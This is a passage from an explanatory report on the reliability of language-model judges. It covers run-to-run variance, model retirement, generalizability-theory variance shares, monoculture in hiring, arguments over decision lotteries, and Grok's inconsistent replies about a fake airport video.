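Few judges have to rank ten nearly equal candidates exactly, and Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that the design of their arithmetic task produced a worst case. A judge that passes or fails clearly different applications should change its verdicts far less often.

In a further experiment, Zhu and Zhang gave the judge one correct solution and nine with deliberate errors. Its verdicts were steadier, differing across four runs a few minutes apart on only 19 of the 765 comparisons between a correct solution and a wrong one. When the error changed the answer by 0.1% to 10%, the judge ranked the wrong solution above the correct one about 20% of the time. Since so few verdicts changed, most of these mistakes must have recurred on every run, which makes them shared error.

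### Retired versions

*LLM Judges as Raters* used Claude Sonnet 4 to score its Portuguese essays but not its English ones, because the provider withdrew access to the model in between. The Portuguese scores remain, but the researcher could no longer use the model to score anything new.

Such retirements are routine. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists three GPT-4 snapshots that the company shut down in March 2026. OpenAI will shut down its GPT-5 and o3 snapshots on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, including the GPT-4.1 snapshot that Zhu and Zhang tested. Yorke also used a pinned GPT-4.1 to compare eight sets of instructions, so nobody will be able to repeat that comparison exactly through OpenAI's standard service after that date. The company's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less,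 but it announced the January shutdowns only three months ahead.

Retiring a model matters most to someone who disputes one of its old verdicts. Suppose an applicant appeals against a rejection after the provider has retired the model that made it. A new model can assess the application, but unless somebody reran the case while the old model was available, nobody can tell whether the old model would have rejected it on nine runs out of ten or on only one.

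Shutting down the old model also limits how well an organisation can link the old judge's scores to the new one's. If it kept the old applications and their scores, it can have the new judge score the same applications and estimate the average shift. But it can no longer rerun the old judge to measure how much its verdicts varied between runs. Unless it did this before the shutdown date, it cannot tell how many of the changed verdicts are due to the new version.

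A retired model may still exist. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, and OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated access to a model after retiring it. Neither arrangement lets an ordinary applicant rerun a verdict. An organisation that uses a downloadable model can keep a copy and rerun old cases for as long as it has suitable hardware and software.

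## Comparing the sources of variation

Reruns, reworded instructions and new models can all change a verdict, but experiments that test them one at a time are hard to compare because each uses its own cases and measure of change. Generalizability theory puts the sources on a common scale. Psychologists developed it for educational tests, where a mark depends on the student, the questions, the examiner and the day. An investigator varies several of these together and estimates how much each adds to the variance of the scores. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter treats a test's questions and examiners as a sample from a larger "universe" that the organisers might have used. A score is dependable if another sample would have given much the same result.

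### Splitting the variance of a score

Suppose several judge models score the same grant applications under several wordings of the instructions, and each request runs more than once. The theory treats every score as a sum:

score = average + item + wording + judge + (item × wording) + (item × judge) + (wording × judge) + run

An item is one case, here an application, and the item term is how far it scores above or below the average application. The wording and judge terms are how strict one set of instructions and one judge generally are. The combined terms, called interactions, are exceptions to these tendencies. For example, if a lenient judge gives one budget a harsh score, that is an item × judge effect. The run term is the change on a rerun with nothing else changed, though in practice it also includes any more complicated interactions that the formula leaves out.

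When these effects are independent, their variances add up. For an average over N items, V wordings, M judges and R runs of each combination, the variance is

σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(judge)/M + σ²(item × wording)/(NV) + σ²(item × judge)/(NM) + σ²(wording × judge)/(VM) + σ²(run)/(NVMR)

Each term shrinks only as the design includes more of what the term is named for, except run-to-run noise, which shrinks as the total number of calls grows. A decision study puts variances from a small trial into this formula to predict how precise a larger design would be.

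The table uses invented variances for scores out of 100. The "100 items" column is for an average over 100 applications with one wording, one judge and one run. Each later column multiplies one of these counts by ten.

| Source | One score | 100 items | 1,000 items | 10 wordings | 10 judges | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wording | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
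| Judge | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.40 | 4.00 |
| Item × wording | 5 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Item × judge | 40 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Wording × judge | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Run | 48 | 0.48 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Total | 200 | 8.93 | 7.19 | 5.75 | 2.74 | 8.50 |
| Standard error | – | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

The judge's general strictness accounts for 2% of the variance of a single score but 45% of the variance of the average score over 100 applications. Its share grows because the same judge's strictness affects every application, while the other large sources of variation cancel out across applications.

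For a single applicant, different sources matter. The grant office wants to measure the item term, so the remaining 100 units are the error in one score. Of these, 48 come from the run, 40 from the judge's bias for or against that particular application, and 4 from its general strictness. If all applicants have the same judge and wording, strictness also doesn't change their ranking, although it can lower some scores below a fixed pass mark.

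### The intraclass correlation and McDonald's omega

The intraclass correlation is the share of variance that comes from differences between items. When one judge scores each item repeatedly, it is σ²(item)/(σ²(item) + σ²(run)). The item variance then includes the judge's biases on particular items, because separating the two requires more than one judge. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, treats this measure as the one-model case of a generalizability formula. An auditor can use the separate variances, but not a single correlation, to decide whether to add reruns or models.

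In *LLM Judges as Raters*, twelve judges scored each Brazilian essay three times at a temperature of 0.7. Differences between the essays and their set topics made up 60.2% of the variance in scores, the judges' general strictness 16.7%, their disagreements about particular essays or topics 15.3%, and reruns 7.8%. These figures imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.91 for two runs of the same judge, but only 0.60 for two judges picked at random. A school that tested only reruns would overestimate how much a student's mark depends on the essay.

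McDonald's omega is a related measure that allows some runs to reflect the underlying judgment better than others. If the errors of different runs are unrelated, it is

ω = (Σλ)² / ((Σλ)² + Σθ)

where λ is how strongly a run reflects the underlying judgment and θ is the variance of its noise. If all n runs are equally good, this reduces to λ²/(λ² + θ/n), the intraclass correlation for an average of n runs. Reruns of an unchanged setup should be equally good, so omega adds little here. It can also look reassuring for the wrong reason. If a single run has a reliability of only 0.5, omega for 100 runs is 0.99, but a user who asks once still gets the reliability of 0.5.

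In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, an early use of omega for this purpose, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) had judges pick the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, 100 times over. They wanted to replace the usual practice of measuring agreement between judges only once. In a preliminary test, they calculated the agreement between three judges for each of 100 repetitions, and it ranged from 0.167 to 1.00. The extremes were rare, with half the values between 0.395 and 0.469, but a researcher who ran the comparison only once could have reported almost any level of agreement.

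### Judges that disagree about particular cases

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) varied items, wordings, judges, temperatures and runs together. The items were 141 usable replies from four chatbots to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety test published by the non-profit MLCommons. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each reply was safe, eight times for each combination of five wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 calls.

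Messing ran similar experiments on political texts and on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. The table gives each source's share of the variance of a single result. MMLU is scored with an answer key instead of a judge, so for MMLU "model" means the model taking the exam.

| Source | Safety | Ideology, rated 1–5 | Ideology, pairs | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 22.1% | 72.4% | 13.1% | 49.6% |
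| Model's general tendency | not counted | 1.7% | 20.7% | 0.5% |
| Item × model | 44.2% | 12.8% | 29.7% | 20.6% |
| Item × wording | 4.0% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| Runs and remainder | 28.5% | 9.1% | 31.4% | 19.8% |

On the safety items, the largest source of variation was disagreement between judges about particular replies. The judges called 94% of replies safe, and most of the variance came from the few borderline ones, such as those in which the chatbot may not have refused firmly enough. Wording had a much smaller effect, also mostly on particular replies.

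Messing tested whether the weaker judges caused the disagreement, using 24 of the items and a stronger panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The better models did not agree more. Disagreement about particular items accounted for 60.6% of the variance with the stronger panel, compared with 23.8% with the original panel on the same items. The exact shares are unstable, though, since the original panel's share was 44.2% on the full set.

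A smaller experiment links disagreement to error, which the variance shares do not measure. Nine people and three judge models classified 50 texts as propaganda or not. The models always matched the human majority on the third of the texts where the setups disagreed least, but only 54.6% of the time on the third where the setups disagreed most.

### From one verdict to an overall safety score

Messing also breaks down the variance in the average safety rate over all 141 replies. The judges' general strictness accounts for 43.8%, differences between items for 20.8%, disagreement about particular items for 16.7%, and wordings that affect one judge more than another for 12.4%. The general effect of wording accounts for less than 0.5%.

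The 44% for single verdicts and the 44% for the average therefore describe different things. Averaging divides the item × judge variance by 423 (141 items times three judges) but divides the variance in strictness only by three. The two sets of shares imply that strictness makes up only about 0.8% of the variance of a single verdict, even though it is the main source of uncertainty in the overall score.

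Whether strictness counts as error depends on the question. If MLCommons wants to know how safe the replies are according to these three judges, the judges' average strictness is part of the definition of the score. If it wants a result that would hold with other reasonable judges, the choice of these three is a source of error. Counting strictness as error also changes the advice. Messing's supplement leaves strictness out of the formula for this average and recommends adding items first, while the main analysis includes it and recommends adding judges.

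### Why more items can make an interval more misleading

An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, and researchers usually calculate the standard error from the spread between items. With one judge and one wording, the judge's strictness doesn't affect this spread because it shifts every score by the same amount.

In the invented example, the usual calculation gives a standard error of 1.4 for 100 applications, but the true figure is 3.0. With 1,000 applications, the calculated figure falls to 0.44 but the true one falls only to 2.7, because the extra applications don't average out the one judge's strictness. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the calculated 95% interval would contain the right value 64% of the time with 100 applications and 25% of the time with 1,000.

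Messing found the same pattern with 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Three models judged the comparisons under five wordings. Intervals based on one model and one wording contained the average of all the setups reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. In the ideology ratings, ordinary intervals from single setups contained the overall average 49% of the time, but on MMLU the figure was 93%, because wording mattered little for two of the three models there.

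In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 MT-Bench questions and judge one another's answers. For GPT-5.2's answers, differences in the judges' strictness made up 21% of the variance of a single score, but about 96% of the variance of one judge's average over the 80 questions. The judges also ranked the models differently, and three different models came first depending on the judge.

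That disagreement over order cannot come from general strictness, which lowers every model's score equally. It arises when some judges favour some models. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, calculated how much this limits a ranking, using 42 combinations of model and instructions. As the number of questions grows, the reliability of a ranking by one judge approaches

σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge))

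and no number of questions can raise it further. On MT-Bench, this ceiling was 0.60 across nine judges, one of them deliberately weak, and 0.80 across the six current ones. When the judges compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them separately, the ceiling rose to 0.99.

### When items or the scoring method dominate

In Messing's ideology experiments, pairwise comparison increased the judges' share of the variance, which seems to contradict Anand's result. The judges either rated 150 texts for conservatism from 1 to 5 or compared texts in pairs. With ratings, differences between the texts made up 72.4% of the variance. With pairs, Claude Haiku chose the first option 5% to 15% of the time, GPT-4o 22% to 34% and Gemini 55% to 71%.

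Position bias probably explains much of this. The judges chose the second text 66% of the time overall, even after Messing balanced the order. Anand's pairwise judges also had a position bias, but Anand ran each comparison in both orders and estimated the effect of position separately. Anand also compared the systems' average performance over many questions, so disagreements about single pairs could cancel out. Pairwise comparison can therefore make a ranking more dependable even when single verdicts vary a lot between judges.

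On MMLU, differences in difficulty between questions made up about 80% of the variance of the average score. Answers are scored against a key, so a judge's strictness could not affect the results. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt wordings. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and a length limit cut off many replies. Messing excluded this wording, but including it and counting the unfinished replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

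The small effect of wording in these experiments thus depends on which wordings count as equivalent. Messing required every version to keep the same criteria, answer format and style of reasoning, and a language model wrote the paraphrases, which may resemble one another more than different people's instructions would. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also argues that wording matters little compared with other sources of variation, based on three broader kinds of prompt, including one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. But wording can account for a small share of the variation on average and still have a large effect where the criteria are vague, as in Zhang's copyright cases, or where the format changes, as in Yorke's label-only setup.

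### Trying several configurations and reporting the best

Variation between setups also lets a developer raise a score without improving the model. Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch, and only the top score became public. Messing estimated how much a developer could gain this way by luck alone.

If K tries are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the best result is too high on average by the standard deviation of the error times the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. In standard tables, this expected maximum is about 0.56 for two tries, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. Most of the overestimate comes from the first few tries, since going from ten to 27 adds less than half a standard deviation.

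The table gives Messing's estimates for 27 tries, in Elo points, the rating scale that Chatbot Arena uses. The first column of results covers the experiment's 4,676 comparisons, a median of 163 per model. The second is a projection for 3,464 votes per model, the median for a new model on the live site.

| Scoring method | Gain in the experiment | Projected gain on the live site |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
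| One judge, one wording | 56 | 41 |
| Three judges, five wordings | 32 | 7 |

A gain of 56 points would make a model appear to win 58% of comparisons against an equally good rival. A gain of that size implies a standard deviation of about 28 points for one try. Collecting more votes removes most of the luck from human voting, but it does little to reduce the luck of picking a favourable judge or wording.

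These estimates apply to a developer who can choose the judge and the wording, for instance when running a public benchmark in-house. They probably overstate the gain on a leaderboard that uses one fixed judge for everyone. That judge would be equally strict with all 27 entries, so the developer could benefit only from smaller effects, such as the judge's preference for one version's style.

### How far the shares carry over to other tasks

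The share of variance attributed to a factor can depend heavily on what an experiment includes. In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, Żatuchin (2026) analysed 12,933 chatbot answers about 20 brands in eight languages. A small text classifier, rather than a judge model, scored how positive each answer was. The language of the question accounted for 26.5% of the variance in scores and the brand for 1.5%.

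Without the English answers, language's share of the variance fell to 5.1%. It stayed between 26.8% and 28.0% when any other single language was left out. The classifier had labelled 36.5% of English answers negative, compared with 0.7% of the rest. Of the eight languages, only English appears in the classifier's documented sentiment training. The English answers may really have been more negative, or the classifier may have missed negative answers in the other languages. The variance shares cannot distinguish between these explanations.

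Treating the remaining 69% as run-to-run noise would also overstate the noise, because that share includes every interaction between brand, language, provider and question. Żatuchin has dropped an earlier recommendation on how to divide requests among reruns, questions, providers and languages. Run-to-run noise can also be underestimated. In Anand's experiment, it appeared to be zero at first because 99.8% of repeated requests returned a stored reply.

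With those cautions, the studies agree that when there is an answer key, the choice of questions is the largest source of uncertainty in an average score. They also agree that when judge models rate safety or quality without a key, the choice of judge usually matters more than paraphrasing or reruns, and for an average over many cases it can outweigh everything else. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the spread in the judges' average scores was 15% to 33% of the scale on four sets of English essays, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

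Run-to-run noise matters mainly for single verdicts. It made up at most 8% to 31% of the variance in those verdicts in the essay, safety, ideology and MMLU experiments, most of which used temperatures above zero. Averaging over a hundred or more cases nearly eliminates it.

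## What happens when many people rely on one judge

Run-to-run noise can't average out across cases for a reader who looks up only one news claim. Its effect on readers as a group depends on whether each reader asks the judge model separately or they all see the same stored verdict.

Suppose that a claim is false and that the judge returns "true" on 30% of runs. The shared part of the squared error is then 0.3² = 0.09, and the noise part is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If n readers call the judge separately, the expected squared error of their average verdict is

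shared part + noise/n = 0.09 + 0.21/n

If each reader gets a separate verdict from the model, the expected squared error of the average verdict is 0.30 for one reader, 0.111 for ten and about 0.090 for a thousand. Averaging reduces the noise but not the error that all the verdicts share. If everyone reads the same stored verdict, there is only one draw, so the expected squared error is 0.30 however many people read it.

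| | 1,000 separate calls | One stored verdict for 1,000 readers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of misled readers | 300 | 300 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 14 | 458 |
| Chance that most readers get the wrong answer | practically zero | 30% |

Each reader has a 30% risk of getting a wrong verdict, whether they all share one stored verdict or each call the judge separately. The choice matters when the harm depends on how many people are wrong together, for example if the readers are about to vote. Separate calls are not always safer then. If the judge wrongly returned "true" on 60% of runs, a thousand separate calls would almost certainly mislead a majority, while a stored verdict would have a 40% chance of being right for everyone.

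### When everyone needs the same answer

Sometimes a disagreement is harmful whichever answer is right. Users of the social network X may get conflicting replies when they ask its chatbot Grok about the same post, and a prediction market needs one answer to decide which bets to pay. If a judge returns "true" with probability p, the chance that n separate calls all agree is

pⁿ + (1−p)ⁿ

| Probability of "true" | 2 users | 10 users | 100 users |
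|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 98.0% | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 0.95 | 90.5% | 59.9% | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 58.0% | 2.8% | practically zero |

If a judge gives its usual answer to a question 95% of the time, a developer who runs each question twice could easily conclude that it is consistent. Yet ten users who ask the same question would all get the same answer only about 60% of the time. Storing one verdict and showing it to everyone would guarantee that they get the same answer, but that answer could still be wrong.

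### Repeated tries

An applicant who can resubmit until the judge returns "pass" needs only one lucky run. If each run passes independently with probability p, the chance of at least one pass in k tries is 1 − (1−p)ᵏ.

| Tries | Weak applicant (p = 0.2) | Strong applicant (p = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 36% | 96% |
| 5 | 67% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 89% | practically 100% |

If everyone gets five tries, the gap between the two applicants' chances of passing shrinks from 60 percentage points to 33. If only some people retry, a weak applicant who tries ten times is more likely to pass than a strong one who tries once. Storing the first verdict prevents an exact resubmission from getting a new verdict, but an applicant who changes a few words may still get one.

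Repeated runs can also harm people. If a website checks every post daily and removes it at the first "fail", a post with a 99% chance of passing each check has only a 37% chance of staying up for 100 days.

### Rejection everywhere

By the same arithmetic, variation between runs can help an applicant who applies to several organisations. Suppose that ten employers use one judge and that an applicant has a 20% chance of passing on each run. If the employers share a stored verdict, the applicant has an 80% chance of ten rejections. If each employer calls the judge separately, that chance falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Variation helps much less when the judge is almost certain to reject someone. Even with separate calls, an applicant with a 1% chance of passing on each run would get ten rejections about 90% of the time.

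Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, describe algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extend the term to similar algorithms and measure one possible harm. They divide the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects by the share expected if the decisions were independent. A ratio above 1 means rejections fall on the same people more often than chance would predict.

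For example, half of a pool of applicants might have a 10% chance of passing and the other half a 90% chance. If ten employers used the same stored verdict for each applicant, all ten would reject 50% of the pool. That share would fall to 17% if each employer called the model separately, and to 0.1% if each decided by an independent coin toss. The first two rates are 512 and about 180 times the coin-toss rate, so run-to-run noise removes only part of the concentration.

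The evidence from real job applications concerns an older kind of algorithm than language models. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position used the results to recommend them or not. The models were deterministic. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so a second application within that time normally used the same results.

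Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If every position had rejected applicants independently at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have received none. Among people who applied to ten, 4% received none. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if rejections had been independent.

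These figures don't show how much of the excess comes from sharing a vendor. Even human recruiters working separately would tend to reject the same weak applicants, but the baseline assumes that rejections are statistically independent. Bommasani and colleagues compare their data with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent invented résumés to 108 large US companies, and the rejections closely matched what independence would predict. But the researchers had made those résumés equally appealing, which removed one of the main reasons for employers to agree.

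### When the number of jobs is fixed

If every organisation accepts anyone above a fixed mark, more people will be accepted somewhere when each organisation makes a separate call to the model than when they all share one result. But if ten employers have ten jobs between them, ten people will get them either way. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) makes this its main reply to the worry that sharing a judge excludes people. A shared ranking need not exclude the runner-up for the first job, who may be the best remaining candidate for the second. Noise can still get a particular person hired, but someone else then goes without a job.

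Peng and Garg worked out who gains and loses in a market with many firms in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023). Every firm wants the best applicants but has only a noisy estimate of how good each one is. The firms either share one estimate of each applicant or make independent ones, and they set their cut-offs to fill their jobs.

When firms share one estimate of each applicant, anyone above the cut-off gets an offer from every firm and can choose their favourite. If the firms' estimates are independent, an applicant needs only one above the cut-off to get an offer. The cut-off is then higher, because many more people have a chance of a lucky estimate. As the number of firms grows, almost all the jobs go to the best applicants, provided that very large errors are rare enough, because a strong applicant's highest estimate is very likely to exceed a weak applicant's highest. Independence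 therefore mainly helps good applicants whose single shared estimate would have been mistakenly low.

Separate calls to one judge model provide only some of this benefit. Peng and Garg assume that the estimates vary around the applicant's true quality, but reruns vary around the judge's average estimate. If that average is wrong for an applicant, more calls will not correct it.

Independent estimates also give an advantage to people who can send more applications. In a simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), people who sent 30 applications were about seven times as likely to find a job as people who sent one when firms ranked applicants at random, and about twice as likely when all the firms used the same language model.

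### A better ranking with worse results

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that firms can hire worse people overall by sharing a ranking that is more accurate than their own. Suppose two firms hire one person each, in random order, from one excellent and two ordinary applicants. A firm's own ranking puts the excellent applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. A shared ranking is slightly more accurate, with 53%, 28.5% and 18.5%.

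If both firms use the shared ranking, they hire its top two, so one of them gets the excellent applicant 81.5% of the time. If they use their own rankings, the first firm hires the excellent applicant 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm has a 65% chance of doing so, because its ranking puts that applicant either first (50%) or second behind the person the first firm hired (15%). The chance that one of the firms gets the excellent applicant is then 50% + 0.5 × 65%, or 82.5%.

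The table gives one firm's chance of hiring the excellent applicant.

| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own ranking | 41.3% | 40.3% |
| This firm uses the shared ranking | 43.3% | 40.8% |

Each firm does better by using the shared ranking, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had used it. The second firm benefits from a newly drawn ranking because the first firm's mistake doesn't carry over. Two firms get some of this benefit if each reruns a judge model, but none if both use its stored ranking.

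The loss in this example is only one percentage point, and a much more accurate shared ranking would remove it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms made the best hires when they used the latest models from several companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this.

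### Different models with the same errors

Employers who choose different judge models may still reject the same people. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

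Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rank résumés for the same job and assumed that each firm would interview the top quarter. If all the firms used one model's ranking, 75% of applicants would get no interview. That share fell to about 20% when 20 firms used randomly chosen models, but it would be only 0.3% if each firm picked applicants independently at random. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job.

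Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses this overlap as a number of independent judges. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the panel carries as much information as

k / (1 + (k−1)r)

independent ones. The variance of their average error, compared with that of a single judge, is r + (1−r)/k. This has the same form as the formula for separate calls: the first term stays and the second shrinks as judges are added. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine models that had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

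All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. A model counted as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people were divided, so some of the 51 may not be clear mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar overlap in judgments of product labels. Its 21 combinations of model and instructions were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so a new set of instructions added less independent information than a new family did.

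Similar training may explain some of this. Bommasani and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the same data were reliably more likely to fail the same people, but the effect of building on the same general-purpose model depended on how developers adapted it. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared how ten language models chose which of two invented applicants to interview, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training raised the share of applicants rejected by every model from 5.6% to 17.3%.

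Part of the increase probably reflects better judgment, because the trained models paid more attention to skills and qualifications. But they were also 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, and eight of the ten showed this decline. An older applicant cannot avoid such a bias by asking for a rerun or applying to a company with a different model.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that how much agreement counts as excessive also depends on how independence is defined and on which models and questions are sampled. Two good judges should both recognize a hopeless application, and two ordinary judges with nothing in common may make the same mistake on a hard question.

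### The case for a deliberate lottery

If a fixed judge can reject the same person everywhere, an organisation might deliberately add randomness to its decisions. Hedden and Raghavan attribute this proposal to the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who argues that people excluded by a shared algorithm could reasonably object to the system if an easily adopted alternative would exclude fewer people.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, add an argument from the philosopher John Broome. Someone who needs or deserves a scarce good has a claim to it, even if another person's claim is slightly stronger. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a new kidney and another has 49%, always choosing the first gives the second no chance of getting the kidney. Broome would hold a lottery in which each person's chance is proportional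 to the strength of their claim. Jain and colleagues also argue that the scores used to compare people are uncertain, so a small difference between them may not be real.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery could favour a very weak claim over a very strong one. Jain and colleagues therefore propose a partial lottery. For example, a funder with 400 applicants and 100 grants could give 50 grants to the top 50 applicants and award the other 50 by weighted lottery among the next 100. In one simulation, a partial lottery reduced the number of people rejected everywhere by more than 20% when there were more than two decision-makers, while lowering the expected share of successful choices by about 2%.

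Jain and colleagues reject ordinary human inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery because nothing ensures that it gives people chances in line with their claims. The same objection applies to a judge model's run-to-run noise. The noise resembles this lottery in that close cases change most often and clear ones hardly ever do, but a case that is close for the judge need not be close on its merits. If the judge misinterprets an excellent proposal, the proposal's chance of passing may be 1%. The odds also depend on the judge's temperature setting, which has nothing to do with anyone's claim.

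### Equal treatment and the right to a reason

When 100 nearly equal applicants compete for 50 grants, half of them must lose, so a lottery that gives each an equal chance may be the most equal treatment available, even though two identical applicants can get different results. This defence depends on scarcity. If anyone who meets a standard can have a licence or a refund, the organisation doesn't need to give two identical applicants different answers. Similarly, a false news claim should not have a 30% chance of being called true. Jain and colleagues themselves exclude criminal trials, where a court should assess each defendant separately.

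Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires lotteries, even for scarce goods. They point out that Broome offers no real argument for giving weaker claims a chance, and that fairness may require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. Even if the ideal chances for two people were 90% and 10%, a certain win for the first would be closer to the ideal than a coin toss. They also note that one algorithm used by everyone can behave randomly. For example, if each employer calls the same judge model separately, the model may give them different verdicts on the same candidate.

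*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) raises another objection, that a simple lottery may change the outcomes of people who are merely unlucky rather than those about whom the algorithm was most uncertain. One of Jain and colleagues' methods avoids this. They retrained a model on 11 samples of Swiss unemployment data and randomized only among people whom some versions selected and others didn't. With one type of model, this lowered the success rate by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for a lottery among the people nearest the cut-off.

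Rejected applicants also have an interest in knowing the reason, because it lets them correct a factual error or improve their next application, and it can expose a forbidden ground such as race. A funder that holds a lottery can truthfully say that the application was nearly equal to others and lost the draw. A judge model on an unlucky run may instead produce a page of criticism that another run would have contradicted, and the applicant might then spend months fixing a budget that didn't need it.

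### When run-to-run noise does damage

The arithmetic suggests six conditions that make run-to-run noise harmful. An organisation can test for each of them.

| Condition | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Many close cases | Rerun a sample of real cases ten times and count how many verdicts change. |
| A hard threshold | Compare the usual gap between two runs' scores with each case's distance from the pass mark. |
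| Decisions based on single verdicts | Check whether a person's outcome depends on one run or on an average. |
| Free retries | Resubmit rejected cases, unchanged and slightly reworded, and see how many pass. |
| A need for one common answer | Ask the same question from many accounts and check whether a disagreement would cause a dispute. |
| No appeal | Send a random sample of passes and rejections to independent reviewers and count the errors that nobody could have challenged. |

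Ten runs can all agree even when a case is close. If a judge passes an application 95% of the time, all ten runs will agree about 60% of the time, so the first test gives only a minimum for the number of close cases.

The conditions matter most when they occur together. A flip rate that hardly affects a ranking of chatbots can matter a great deal when a grant office runs the model once on each application and rejects every application that scores below a fixed cutoff.

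An appeal helps only if it adds information. If the office reruns the judge once for everyone who appeals, a deserving applicant with a 70% chance of passing ends up with a 91% chance, but an undeserving one with a 20% chance ends up with a 36% chance. Applicants who passed by mistake have no reason to appeal, so reruns on appeal can only increase the number of wrong passes.

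## Public fact-checks and the settlement of prediction markets

On the social network X, users can ask about any post by tagging the chatbot Grok in a reply, often with just "is this true?" Each request is a separate call to the model, while a prediction market, where people bet on whether an event will happen, needs one verdict for everybody.

### The airport video

In June 2025, in the first days of a war between Israel and Iran, an X user posted an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport as real footage from Tel Aviv and challenged people to check it with Grok. The video was viewed more than 6.8 million times. According to the Digital Forensic Research Lab's investigation *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, users tagged Grok about the video 353 times and received 312 replies.

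Some of Grok's replies said the airport had not been destroyed and others confirmed damage from strikes, sometimes within the same minute. Other replies said the video showed Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Some of these cited text that does not appear in the video, such as "Beirut Airport". The only text in the video is "Tel Aviv", in Arabic.

X later displayed a Community Note under the post. Users write these notes, and X shows those that other users rate favourably enough. Before the note appeared, 31% of the replies confirmed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. If two people who asked in that period had compared replies, the chance that only one had a confirmation would have been 2 × 0.31 × 0.69, or about 43%. Counting replies that confirmed the damage but placed it at another airport raises these figures to 34% and 45%. Some of the differing pairs would not flatly contradict each other, because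 the replies that did not confirm the damage include other explanations as well as denials.

People also worded their questions differently, and the posts and news reports that Grok could draw on changed by the hour, so the 43% does not measure how often Grok's answer changes when the same question is rerun under the same conditions. However, the contradictions within a single minute suggest that changing news was not the only cause.

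The cause made little difference to the people who asked. Since the replies are public, someone who wanted to defend the video could use a screenshot of a confirmation somebody else had received, without having to ask repeatedly.

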